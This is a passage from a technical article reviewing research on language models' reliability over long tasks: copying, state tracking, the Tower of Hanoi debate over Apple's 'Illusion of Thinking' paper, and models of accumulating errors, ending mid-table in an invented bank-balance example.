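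DeepSeek-R1 struggled most when the list had far fewer links, about 70, because the chains between connected variables are longest there. Its error rate rose from 0.04% for chains of three links to 0.78% for chains of seven. That is still very low, but seven links is short by the standards of the other tests here. DeepSeek-R1 also made more errors when it answered ten questions about the same list in one conversation than when it answered only one.

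### Copying

Copying needs no arithmetic, and each symbol the model writes can help it find its place. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy their sequences of identical items into a tool call, a structured message that a model sends to another program. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied exactly up to 420 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448, about five times as far as it could count. Beyond those lengths, Gemini left out blocks of 50 to 200 items and Claude repeated material. An agent that copies long, repetitive data into a tool call could therefore corrupt the data without any visible error. Passing a reference to the stored data instead avoids the problem.

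In June 2026, Wen and colleagues gave more varied strings to five models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6-Plus. The strings had between 128 and about 4,000 symbols, each one token long, and a copy with a single wrong symbol counted as a failure. To make one type of string, the researchers started with a random symbol and repeatedly wrote out the whole string, another random symbol, and the whole string again:

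`0` → `010` → `0101010` → `010101000101010`

The other type was a random mixture of 95% a's and 5% b's. All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings, and their accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%. They had similar trouble with a more realistic task, turning 200 to 500 readings from a simulated physics experiment into a Python list. The readings came from repeating signals such as triangle waves.

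These results do not isolate the effect of length, because a longer string gives the model more chances to make a mistake and, in strings of these types, also contains more repeated passages. Wen and colleagues therefore ran another test using only 1,000-symbol strings. They repeated a random block of 4 to 10 symbols to fill each string, then flipped each symbol with some probability. With blocks of four, a 2% chance of flipping leaves about 92% of the blocks intact, and a 20% chance leaves about 41%.

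At every block size, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus copied less accurately when more of the blocks were intact. Length did not change, so it can't be the cause. We would expect this result if the models partly rely on the shortcut that Wen and colleagues found in small transformers, which is to find the next symbol by matching the last few. In a repetitive string, those symbols can match in the wrong place.

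This test is useful partly because it doesn't require knowing what lengths the models trained on. A procedure that copied symbols one at a time, in order, should be as accurate on repetitive strings as on other strings of the same length. Training on similar strings may not be enough to fix the problem. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-8B, on strings with unequal numbers of the two symbols, and it still made copying errors.

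Gemini ran with a low level of reasoning, and DeepSeek and Qwen ran with none. More reasoning might improve the results, for example by letting a model split the string into numbered pieces first.

### Tracking changes through a long document

StateBench tests the ability to follow changing information through a long text, which people need more often. The Allen Institute for AI's introduction to the benchmark, *StateBench*, compares the four levels, in order, to a birth date that never changes, a thermostat where only the latest setting matters, a running score in a game, and a ball under cups that a magician keeps swapping.

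The researchers tested open models trained by the institute, including two with 7 billion parameters: Olmo 3, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid, which also has recurrent layers. They also tested four commercial models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The open models chose from five possible final states, while the commercial models had to write out the final values.

| Level | Open models with 7 billion parameters | Commercial models |
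|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | good |
| 2 | about 90%, and lower on long inputs | good |
| 3 | not tested | falls to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |
| 4 | chance at every length | falls to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |

The commercial models' results at levels 3 and 4 are a clear case of short tests overstating what a model can do. Input length alone is unlikely to explain these results, because the four versions of each problem differ only in the kind of update, and the models did well at levels 1 and 2.

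At level 4, a short test would not have overstated the open models' ability, because they were already guessing on the shortest problems. Their training is also better documented. Ai2 notes that none of them was trained on sequences longer than 64,000 tokens, so any longer test is outside their training range. We still don't know how many problems of this kind their training included below that length, or how long those problems were.

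StateBench also suggests that written reasoning, which succeeds on running totals, extends the range of lengths a model can handle but doesn't make it unlimited. In a level 3 problem, as in a running total, a model can write down the current value after every update. On Dai and Fan's running-total task, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached its limit at 276 updates, and the other two models had not reached theirs when the test stopped at 320. A StateBench problem of 10,000 tokens contains at least several hundred updates, and the longest problems contain 64,000.

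The wording of the problem matters here as well. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* presents every problem in six formats. Here is the same kind of update, copying one value over another, in three of them:

| Format | Update |
|---|---|
| Code | `TMP <- b;` |
| Spreadsheet | Copy the current contents of cell B1 into scratch cell. |
| RULER | The special magic number for temporary becomes the number currently assigned to silver. |

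The open models did much better on problems in the format of RULER, an older benchmark for long documents, than on the spreadsheet versions. The RULER format should be harder, because it also puts lines from an unrelated essay between the updates. Small models were nearly perfect on level 1 problems in the RULER format but close to chance on the same problems in the spreadsheet format. The models with 7 billion parameters also stayed accurate on longer sequences in the RULER format. The models may have seen more text like the RULER format in training.

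For each open model, the table shows the score from the format that suited it best. Using only the spreadsheet format, a tester would have concluded that some of these models could not track even a value that never changes.

### Larger rules

In all these tests, the problem grows but the rule stays the same. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) also made the rule larger. They gave models a grammar, which is a list of rules for building strings out of smaller parts, and asked whether a particular string followed it. The grammars ranged from a handful of rules to several hundred, and the model had to find and combine the relevant ones.

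Accuracy fell as the grammars and strings became more complex, and even the best models of mid-2025 did little better than chance on the hardest problems. Current models may well do better, so the more lasting finding is that the models changed their method as problems got harder. They tended to apply the given rules on easier problems, but increasingly switched to rough guesses based on how the string looked on harder ones. A test with small grammars would therefore have measured a method that the models stopped using on large ones.

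## The dispute over reasoning models and the Tower of Hanoi

The best-known length sweep of reasoning models comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. It reported that such models fail completely on four puzzles once the puzzles pass a certain size. Newspapers covered the paper, and critics published rebuttals the same month. Most of the argument was about the Tower of Hanoi and what it means when a model can't write out a long solution to a puzzle whose rule it seems to know.

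### The puzzle

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs. A stack of disks stands on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to get the stack onto the third peg. The player moves one disk at a time, always from the top of a peg, and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. For n disks, the solution is:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
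3. Move the n − 1 disks from the middle peg onto it.

Steps 1 and 3 are the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the player solves them in the same way, and so on down to a single disk. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(1) = 1 and

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1,

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2^n − 1. No solution is shorter, because the largest disk can't move until all the others stand on one peg, and they all have to move again afterwards.

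Each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to choose. Every other move takes the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk in place. Adding disks therefore makes the solution longer without making any step harder, so the puzzle is well suited to testing the effect of length. But each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the test can only increase length in large jumps.

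### What the Apple team reported

Shojaee and colleagues compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 answers at each puzzle size. A program checked every move and accepted any legal solution, even one longer than necessary.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move n disks to another peg | 2^n − 1 |
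| Checker Jumping | make n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | get n actors and their n agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | roughly proportional to n |
| Blocks World | rearrange n blocks in stacks, moving only top blocks | roughly proportional to n |

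The results differed by puzzle size. On small puzzles, models without reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the right solution early, then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, reasoning helped. On large ones, both kinds scored about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with reasoning was nearly perfect at five disks, and the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight.

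Two other results seemed to suggest a deeper problem. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most were far below their token limits. When the researchers put the algorithm in the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

The second result would be unsurprising if the models already knew the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi. A reminder would not help them, because their trouble would be in carrying it out. The researchers reply that Checker Jumping is less familiar and that its algorithm didn't help either. But the algorithm they supplied was a search procedure that tries moves and backtracks when they fail, so a model following it still had to find the solution.

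### Room for the answer

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected that the models may have reached their output limits. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
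| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

The token limit rules out 13 disks, but most models failed before nine. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment put the limit much lower by wrongly assuming that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, add that reasoning can use up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens before the list begins. The remaining tokens are still enough for 12 disks.

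Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks and noted that, with ten disks, models typically made their first mistake within about 100 moves, long before they could run out of output space.

A model can also stop before it has to. Lawsen cites answers in which a model described the pattern instead of listing the remaining moves. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on puzzles of 2 to 12 disks. They used other language models to sort failures into wrong attempts and cases where the tested model stopped, writing that the answer would be too long.

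| Model | Share of failures in which it gave up |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

Apple's team studied the two models at the top most closely, so Lawsen's suspicion was reasonable. The figures are rough, because the sorting disagreed with human judges on about a fifth of cases. Giving up was also sometimes right, because a 12-disk solution would have taken about 102,000 tokens, at about 25 tokens per move with Claude's tokeniser in this test's format, which is well over Claude's limit.

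But models that don't give up may still fail. Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on successful reasoning that contained no complaints about length. On seven-disk puzzles, the share of answers with such complaints fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more puzzle out of 30.

In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the objection more directly in a replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently at about eight disks and above, in ten trials at each size. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving disks back and forth endlessly. Output length is therefore an unlikely explanation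 for Gemini's failures. Accumulated small mistakes could still explain them, because the model had to get all 255 moves right to solve eight disks.

### Impossible crossings and easy long ones

The objection to River Crossing was correct. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the Apple team had counted failures on those puzzles against the models. The team dropped these cases from the revised paper, but replied that most models already failed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

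Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the river-crossing puzzle using only solvable cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-person boat, which the Apple team used for three pairs, so not all reasoning models of the time shared the early failure. With a four-person boat, it solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

The 100-pair puzzle is easy because one pair can ferry all the others across. That pair takes a second pair over, returns alone, and repeats. Nobody is separated from their agent, so the safety rule never restricts their moves. The solution takes 197 moves (99 across and 98 back), but they all repeat the same pattern. With five pairs and a boat for three, few sequences work, and finding one takes careful planning.

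Lawsen had made the same point about the whole study, arguing that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues largely agree. The models they tested solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves but failed on River Crossing puzzles that needed about 10. They suggest that River Crossing may be rarer in training data, and they compare sizes only within one type of puzzle.

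Even within one puzzle, a longer solution can be easier. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the current Checker Jumping board and a strategy for the puzzle, and asked for one move and the resulting board. They repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead, then went on to the next move.

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% |
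| 14 | 224 | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% |

The model's score was perfect with 14 checkers of each colour but collapsed with 15, so a test that stopped at 14 would not have shown the failure. The model was nearly always right on most moves but consistently wrong on a few. Its usual mistake on the hardest moves was to add an extra checker to a long run of blue ones when it wrote out the new board. This resembles the trouble models have counting identical items and has little to do with the rules of Checker Jumping. When the researchers had the model predict eight moves ahead and combined overlapping predictions, it solved every puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour.

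In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, errors were spread much more evenly. With up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini made mistakes on at most 8% of attempts at any step. Voting can correct an error rate that low, and other researchers have used a similar method to complete a solution of about a million moves.

### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about whether a model can reason through many steps.

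Both sides have a point, because writing a program and listing the moves test different abilities. A correct program expresses the rule for any number of disks, so a model that can write one has the rule in a form that a computer can use. The model may still be unable to apply the rule on its own, which is what listing the moves tests. That may not matter to a user who can run the program.

A program can also contain a wrong rule. Khan and colleagues gave two models Python and a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a plausible but faulty plan and gave an invalid solution. The reasoning model o4-mini also started with a faulty plan, but it ran a simulation in which the plan failed, then switched to a plan that worked. Without Python, o4-mini had sometimes answered that smaller, solvable puzzles were impossible.

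### Chance errors and lost positions

A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. Over thousands of tokens, one unlucky choice could spoil the solution. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. It collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random choice it had solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

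So random choice did not cause the collapse, but slips still could have, since the most probable token can also be wrong. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) kept the puzzle at ten disks, varied only how many opening moves the model had to list, and found a similar collapse, consistent with small errors building up.

The shorter puzzles are harder to explain in this way. Models failed on a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve and a Checker Jumping puzzle that takes 24. A model that errs rarely enough to complete 100 moves of the Tower of Hanoi should rarely fail within 11 moves. This rules out a single error rate for all the puzzles, but each puzzle could have its own rate, and Pushkin and Abbé's results suggest that the rate varies even between moves in the same puzzle.

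Another possibility is that the models lost track of where the disks were. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, October 2025) tested this with an interactive version of the Tower of Hanoi. The model made one move at a time through a tool, which blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 failed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often returned to earlier positions and repeated the same moves.

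Showing a model the position was therefore not enough. This is weaker evidence about reasoning models, because both models ran without reasoning and only once at each size. The interactive version may also be harder in one respect, because a model that writes the whole solution can recite a familiar sequence, while a model in the interactive version has to work out each move from the current position. The o4-mini results suggest that a model can do this quite reliably if the prompt includes a strategy and leaves out the history of earlier moves.

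### Newer models

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues came closest to repeating Apple's tests with mostly newer models in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026). They tested six models, all released in 2025, without tools on nine puzzles, including Apple's Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. All six solved the Tower of Hanoi at the two easiest levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse at level 4. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level, but it lasted longest at Checker Jumping, and it and Gemini 3 Pro did best at River Crossing.

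These results show that newer models still had limits, but not how far those limits had moved, because a level is a grade of difficulty and can't be compared directly with the eight disks of the earlier tests. It is also unclear whether GPT-5 Pro wrote wrong moves or stopped before finishing, because the paper describes it as collapsing on this puzzle but almost never overall, and the scoring uses "collapse" only for incomplete or unreadable answers.

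The evidence that models can produce long solutions is clearer for Blocks World. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro to build a tower from 4 to 220 blocks buried in other towers. Some of its plans for more than 100 blocks were the shortest possible, which still meant hundreds of steps. Across the whole range, about 58% of its plans worked and 21% were as short as possible. The model succeeded only some of the time over a wide range of sizes below the point where it failed consistently.

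The Google test differed from Apple's, which allowed only three stacks and required the model to interleave their blocks. In Google's test, each block to retrieve was in its own tower, so the model could handle them one by one. When the researchers put two of these blocks in each tower, the model succeeded about as often, but only 10% of its plans were as short as possible.

No one seems to have published results for models released in 2026 on the Tower of Hanoi with different numbers of disks and without tools. The eight-disk limit was measured on models from 2025, so it doesn't establish the limit of current ones.

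### What the dispute settled

The main observation held up. Several reasoning models from 2025 could not reliably list the moves for eight or more disks, even though the list would easily have fit in their output. The River Crossing results are not good evidence of a general limit. The claim that reasoning doesn't help on small puzzles is doubtful, since Su and colleagues found that reasoning models consistently did better on the Tower of Hanoi, though again in single runs.

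The dispute also exposed some avoidable mistakes in test design. A tester needs to check that every puzzle has a solution and that the answer fits within the token limit. A score of zero should come with a count of how many answers contained a wrong move, stopped early or ran out of tokens. Plotting accuracy against the number of moves, as well as the number of disks, also helps. Going from seven disks to ten makes the solution about eight times as long, so a fairly gradual decline per move can look like a sudden collapse when plotted against disks.

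None of this shows whether the models had learned the rule but made mistakes applying it, or had learned something else. A model that follows the rule but makes occasional mistakes should do equally well on the first 100 moves with ten disks or 12, because those moves are identical. Solving the 12-disk puzzle starts with moving 11 disks to the middle peg, which starts with moving ten to the third, and that is the complete ten-disk solution. In Apple's data, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. If that difference is real, the size of the puzzle changed how the model handled identical moves. But the point of first failure varied widely between attempts, and 25 answers at each size are too few to be sure.

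## Telling accumulated slips from a missing rule

Wei thinks a model that ever breaks a rule with no exceptions has not learned it, so no failure is a slip. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, arguing that a model can have the rule and the plan and still fail long problems because it occasionally makes a mistake carrying them out. Pushkin and Abbé agree with them, and point out that long runs fail even when the plan is trivial or the prompt supplies it.

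Wei has some evidence that slips are avoidable. After training on 16-digit addition, a small network that Wei designed added million-digit numbers without error. But the design includes a mechanism that pulls each intermediate state back to the nearest valid symbol, because small errors would otherwise build up. So Wei's own theory treats noise as a cause of failure separate from a missing rule. A network without that mechanism could have the right rule for every column and still get a long enough sum wrong.

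### The simplest model of slips

Suppose a model performs each step correctly with probability p, whatever happened before, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and its chance of getting n steps right is p^n. The horizon length H is the number of steps at which success falls to a stated rate s:

p^H = s, so H × ln p = ln s, and H = ln s / ln p.

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

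| Step accuracy | Success on 5 steps | Horizon at 80% success | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 95% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than five percentage points to the score on a five-step test but makes the horizon ten times as long.

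For the 50% horizon to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and then 16, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. The gains shrink each time, so progress on a short test can seem to stall while the length of task a model can complete keeps doubling. This is the "illusion" in the title of Sinha and colleagues' paper. Two models can therefore look much the same on a short test when one can complete tasks ten times as long.

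The formula assumes that step accuracy is constant, that mistakes are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Sinha and colleagues adopted these assumptions only for the derivation, and their experiments show that the first two often fail.

### Keeping a running total

They designed a task that requires no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "river" is 12 and "stone" is −30, the correct totals for river, stone, river are 12, −18 and −6.

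The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning off. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. A constant step accuracy of about 95.5% would get about half of the runs that far, but first-turn performance suggests a higher accuracy. In both families, larger models went longer without a mistake, although the task needs no more knowledge than the smaller ones had.

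Models made almost no errors over long runs when they only looked up numbers or only added two numbers. Accuracy fell slowly when they were given the numbers and kept a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that an even simpler total, a written counter that goes up by one each turn, stays accurate where this running sum fails. Step accuracy therefore depends on how much a model has to do within one step, and measuring the parts separately can overestimate it.

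Reasoning made a large difference in another experiment, in which the researchers gave each model all the words at once and looked for the longest list it could sum with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than about six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the p^n formula, Gemini's result implies a step accuracy of about 99.8% and GPT-5's about 99.99%, so both would score at least 99% on a five-word test. All of these models date from 2025, so the differences matter more here than the limits.

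### When one mistake leads to another

In the turn-by-turn task, the accuracy of individual turns fell as a run went on. The researchers judged each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so an earlier wrong total did not by itself make later turns count as wrong. The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the model reading its own mistakes.

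To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's answers before turn 100 with totals that contained a chosen share of errors. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, but smaller models still did worse than at turn 1, so length had some effect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell in both large and small models, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. It probably happens because language models learn to continue the pattern of a text, so earlier wrong totals make another wrong total more likely.

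Qwen3 models with reasoning on showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning text did not refer back to those answers. Gemma 3 models still showed the effect when they worked step by step, so writing out steps was not enough to prevent it. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals did not fully solve the problem, partly because they made new mistakes while checking. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped.

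Models can also repeat specific wrong answers from earlier in a conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice questions after a conversation that contained wrong answers. When the models answered incorrectly, they often chose an option that had already appeared as a mistake, and they did this more often when the conversation contained more mistakes. The researchers had picked the wrong options at random, so the models were not just making errors they were likely to make anyway.

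However, self-conditioning does not shorten the horizon as Sinha and colleagues define it, because they count a run as successful only until its first mistake, and until then the model has no mistakes to read. It matters when a run can still succeed after a mistake, because it makes recovery harder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models such runs as moving between clean, contaminated and failed states, and finds that long-run survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs errors.

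Agents, models that carry out tasks by taking many actions, show a similar pattern. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labels every step in their runs as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce nearly the same numbers even if mistakes didn't cause more mistakes. Suppose 90% of steps belong to easy tasks with a 2% error rate, 10% belong to hard tasks with a 60% error rate, and mistakes within each task are independent. A step that follows a correct one would be wrong 4.5% of the time, and a step that follows a wrong one would be wrong 47% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* raises the same concern about most of the evidence from agents.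 The experiments with rewritten histories are more convincing because the researchers decided which runs contained errors.

For agents, then, p^n is mainly a baseline for comparing results. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls it a useful null model, not an established law, and reports that long runs tend either to go well or to derail completely.

### Fitting a curve to the failures

*A model of errors in transformers* defines a slip differently. To write a token, a transformer first produces a vector (a list of numbers), then chooses a token whose own vector is close to it. Slightly imprecise attention makes the first vector slightly off, but the model still chooses the right token as long as the deviation stays below a threshold. On longer problems, more irrelevant tokens contribute to the deviation, so it grows, and mistakes become common once its typical size approaches the threshold.

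The resulting formula has two parameters, r and q. The noise rate r sets how quickly the deviation grows with the length c, and q is the number of directions in which the vector can go wrong, or roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. For whole-number q, accuracy is the probability that

(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_q²) / q < 1 / (r × c²),

where each z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. (The researchers write this with an incomplete gamma function, which also allows fractional q.) At a length of 1/√r, the typical deviation equals the threshold, and accuracy is around 60% for common values of q. At much greater lengths, accuracy falls in proportion to c^(−q).

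The next table compares this curve, with q = 4 and 1/√r = 60, to a p^n curve that has the same accuracy at length 60.

| Length | Constant step accuracy (p^n) | Growing deviation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 88% | almost 100% |
| 30 | 77% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 59% | 59% |
| 120 | 35% | 9% |
| 240 | 12% | 0.7% |

If slips follow the right-hand column, a model can go from nearly perfect at length 30 to nearly useless at length 120 while following the same procedure. A tester who saw only the scores at lengths 15 and 30 would have no reason to expect the drop.

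The researchers tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The tasks included reversing a list, repeatedly multiplying and adding small numbers, several kinds of arithmetic, and the Tower of Hanoi. The formula fitted the results in almost every case, while assuming a constant, independent error rate per output token fitted them badly. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1/√r was about 61 items in list reversal and 7 digits in multiplication by a fixed four-digit number. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the values were 141 items and 11 digits.

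The curve did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary decimal addition at all, because accuracy went up and down erratically as the numbers got longer. When the prompt required a digit-by-digit algorithm, the model's results did fit. The researchers suspect that without that instruction, the model uses different methods at different lengths. That would be a third possibility, besides one rule with slips and no rule at all.

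They also tried to reduce the noise with a new prompt that had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that every digit carried a label for its place. This raised 1/√r for multiplication from about 7 digits to 16, and Flash with the new prompt did better than Pro with the ordinary one. The noise explanation predicts such an improvement, but the prompt also changed the method of multiplication, which may have helped for other reasons.

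The good fits show that small errors could accumulate into a collapse. They are weaker evidence that this happened, because the researchers chose two parameters separately for each task and model, and the data fit about as well if the deviation is assumed to grow with the square root of the length. A curve of accuracy against length also gives little evidence about which procedure a model is following.

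Laber and colleagues fitted a more gradual curve to their length sweep of five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models:

accuracy = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν).

The decay scale ν is the number of items over which accuracy falls about 63% of the way to its floor. If accuracy starts at 100% and the floor is zero, the curve is the p^n model with ν = −1/ln p. A decay scale of 26 then corresponds to a step accuracy of 96.2%, and a scale of 363 to 99.7%. For each task, the table uses whichever version of the analysis better predicted held-out results.

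| Parameters | Summing n numbers | Finding the item at a position | Checking n brackets | Parity of n bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 26 | 75 | 27 | 25 |
| 7 billion | 67 | 202 | 42 | 81 |
| 14 billion | 131 | 615 | 39 | 57 |
| 32 billion | 212 | 287 | 45 | 42 |
| 70 billion | 363 | 679 | 34 | 103 |

In the summing task, doubling a model's size multiplied the decay scale by about 1.6, so larger models lasted longer, but not in proportion to their size. For brackets and parity, the decay scale may not have grown with model size at all, because the range of plausible estimates included zero growth.

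Those two results depend heavily on how the floor is set. On long problems, the larger models scored about 50%, the same as guessing, while the smallest often failed to finish and scored near zero. The version in the table gives each model its own floor. With a single floor for all sizes, the 70-billion-parameter model's decay scale rises to about 360 for both tasks, but that version predicted the held-back results worse. The comparison is also weaker because the largest model was built on Llama and the others on Qwen, so they differ in more than size.

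### Checks that separate the two

A whole-task score can't distinguish a slip from a missing rule, but several other measurements help if the model writes down its intermediate states.

One way to tell accumulated slips from a missing rule is to measure step accuracy by position. The tester checks whether each state follows correctly from the one the model wrote just before it, so a single mistake counts only once. On the simplest assumption, that slips are equally likely at every step, step accuracy is the same at step 5 and step 500. A sudden drop at a particular position suggests that the procedure stops working there. A slow decline is ambiguous, because long inputs, self-conditioning and a rule that matters only in later steps can all cause it.

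Restarting the model from a correct state removes the effect of earlier mistakes. Wang, Wang and colleagues did this with games of rock-paper-scissors in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026). The models read 1,000 rounds in which one player followed a simple rule, such as copying the opponent's last move, and then had to continue the game. In a separate test, they predicted only the next move from a correct history. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

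| Model | Next move correct, when the model had identified the player | Next move correct, all games |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.0% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 66.7% | 52.5% |

The top two models could usually apply the rule once, so some of their errors in the full continuation probably came from failing to keep applying it. The bottom two often got even a single move wrong, including when they had named the right player. In the continuations, whether a model followed the rule was mostly settled in the early rounds, which we would not expect if slips were steadily accumulating.

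If a model fails because it does not have the rule, stating the rule should help. Wang and colleagues tested this with random sequences of the letters A, B and C, in which the probabilities for the next letter depended on the previous 1, 2, 4 or 8 letters. Some prompts gave only the beginning of a sequence, and others also gave the rule and its probabilities. Most models did much worse when eight letters mattered. Neither stating the rule nor giving a longer sample of the sequence reliably fixed this, although a simple program that counted patterns in the sample did comparatively well.

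So the models' difficulty was at least partly in using the rule. This does not show that they had the rule and only slipped, because eight letters can form 6,561 histories, and a model may be unable to match the current one to the right probabilities at all. Improvement after a model is given the rule is therefore more informative than no improvement. The same applies to the Tower of Hanoi, where giving models the algorithm did not prevent collapse.

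The shape of the decline is a weaker guide. If step accuracy is constant, success on 2n steps should be the square of success on n steps, so 90% at 20 steps implies 81% at 40. A steeper fall could mean a missing rule, but it could equally come from the threshold effect, which makes the abrupt collapse in counting hard to interpret. A mixture of easy and hard problems makes the decline flatten out instead, because at longer lengths the model solves only the easy ones.

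Running the same problem again also helps. Random slips should fall in different places each time, whereas a wrong rule should produce the same mistake at the same step. Each attempt needs a fresh conversation, since a model that can see its earlier wrong answer may copy it. Repeated mistakes show which steps to examine, but they don't prove that a rule is missing, because some steps may be harder to carry out, as with the long runs of identical checkers in Checker Jumping.

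### An invented example

Suppose a tester asks three models to track the balances of bank accounts. Each account opens with 100 coins, and every step adds or removes up to 24. If a withdrawal leaves the balance below zero, the bank takes another 5 coins as a fee. The prompt shows a few worked examples, including one with a fee, but does not state the rules. The models write the balance after every step.

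| Measurement | Model A | Model B | Model C |
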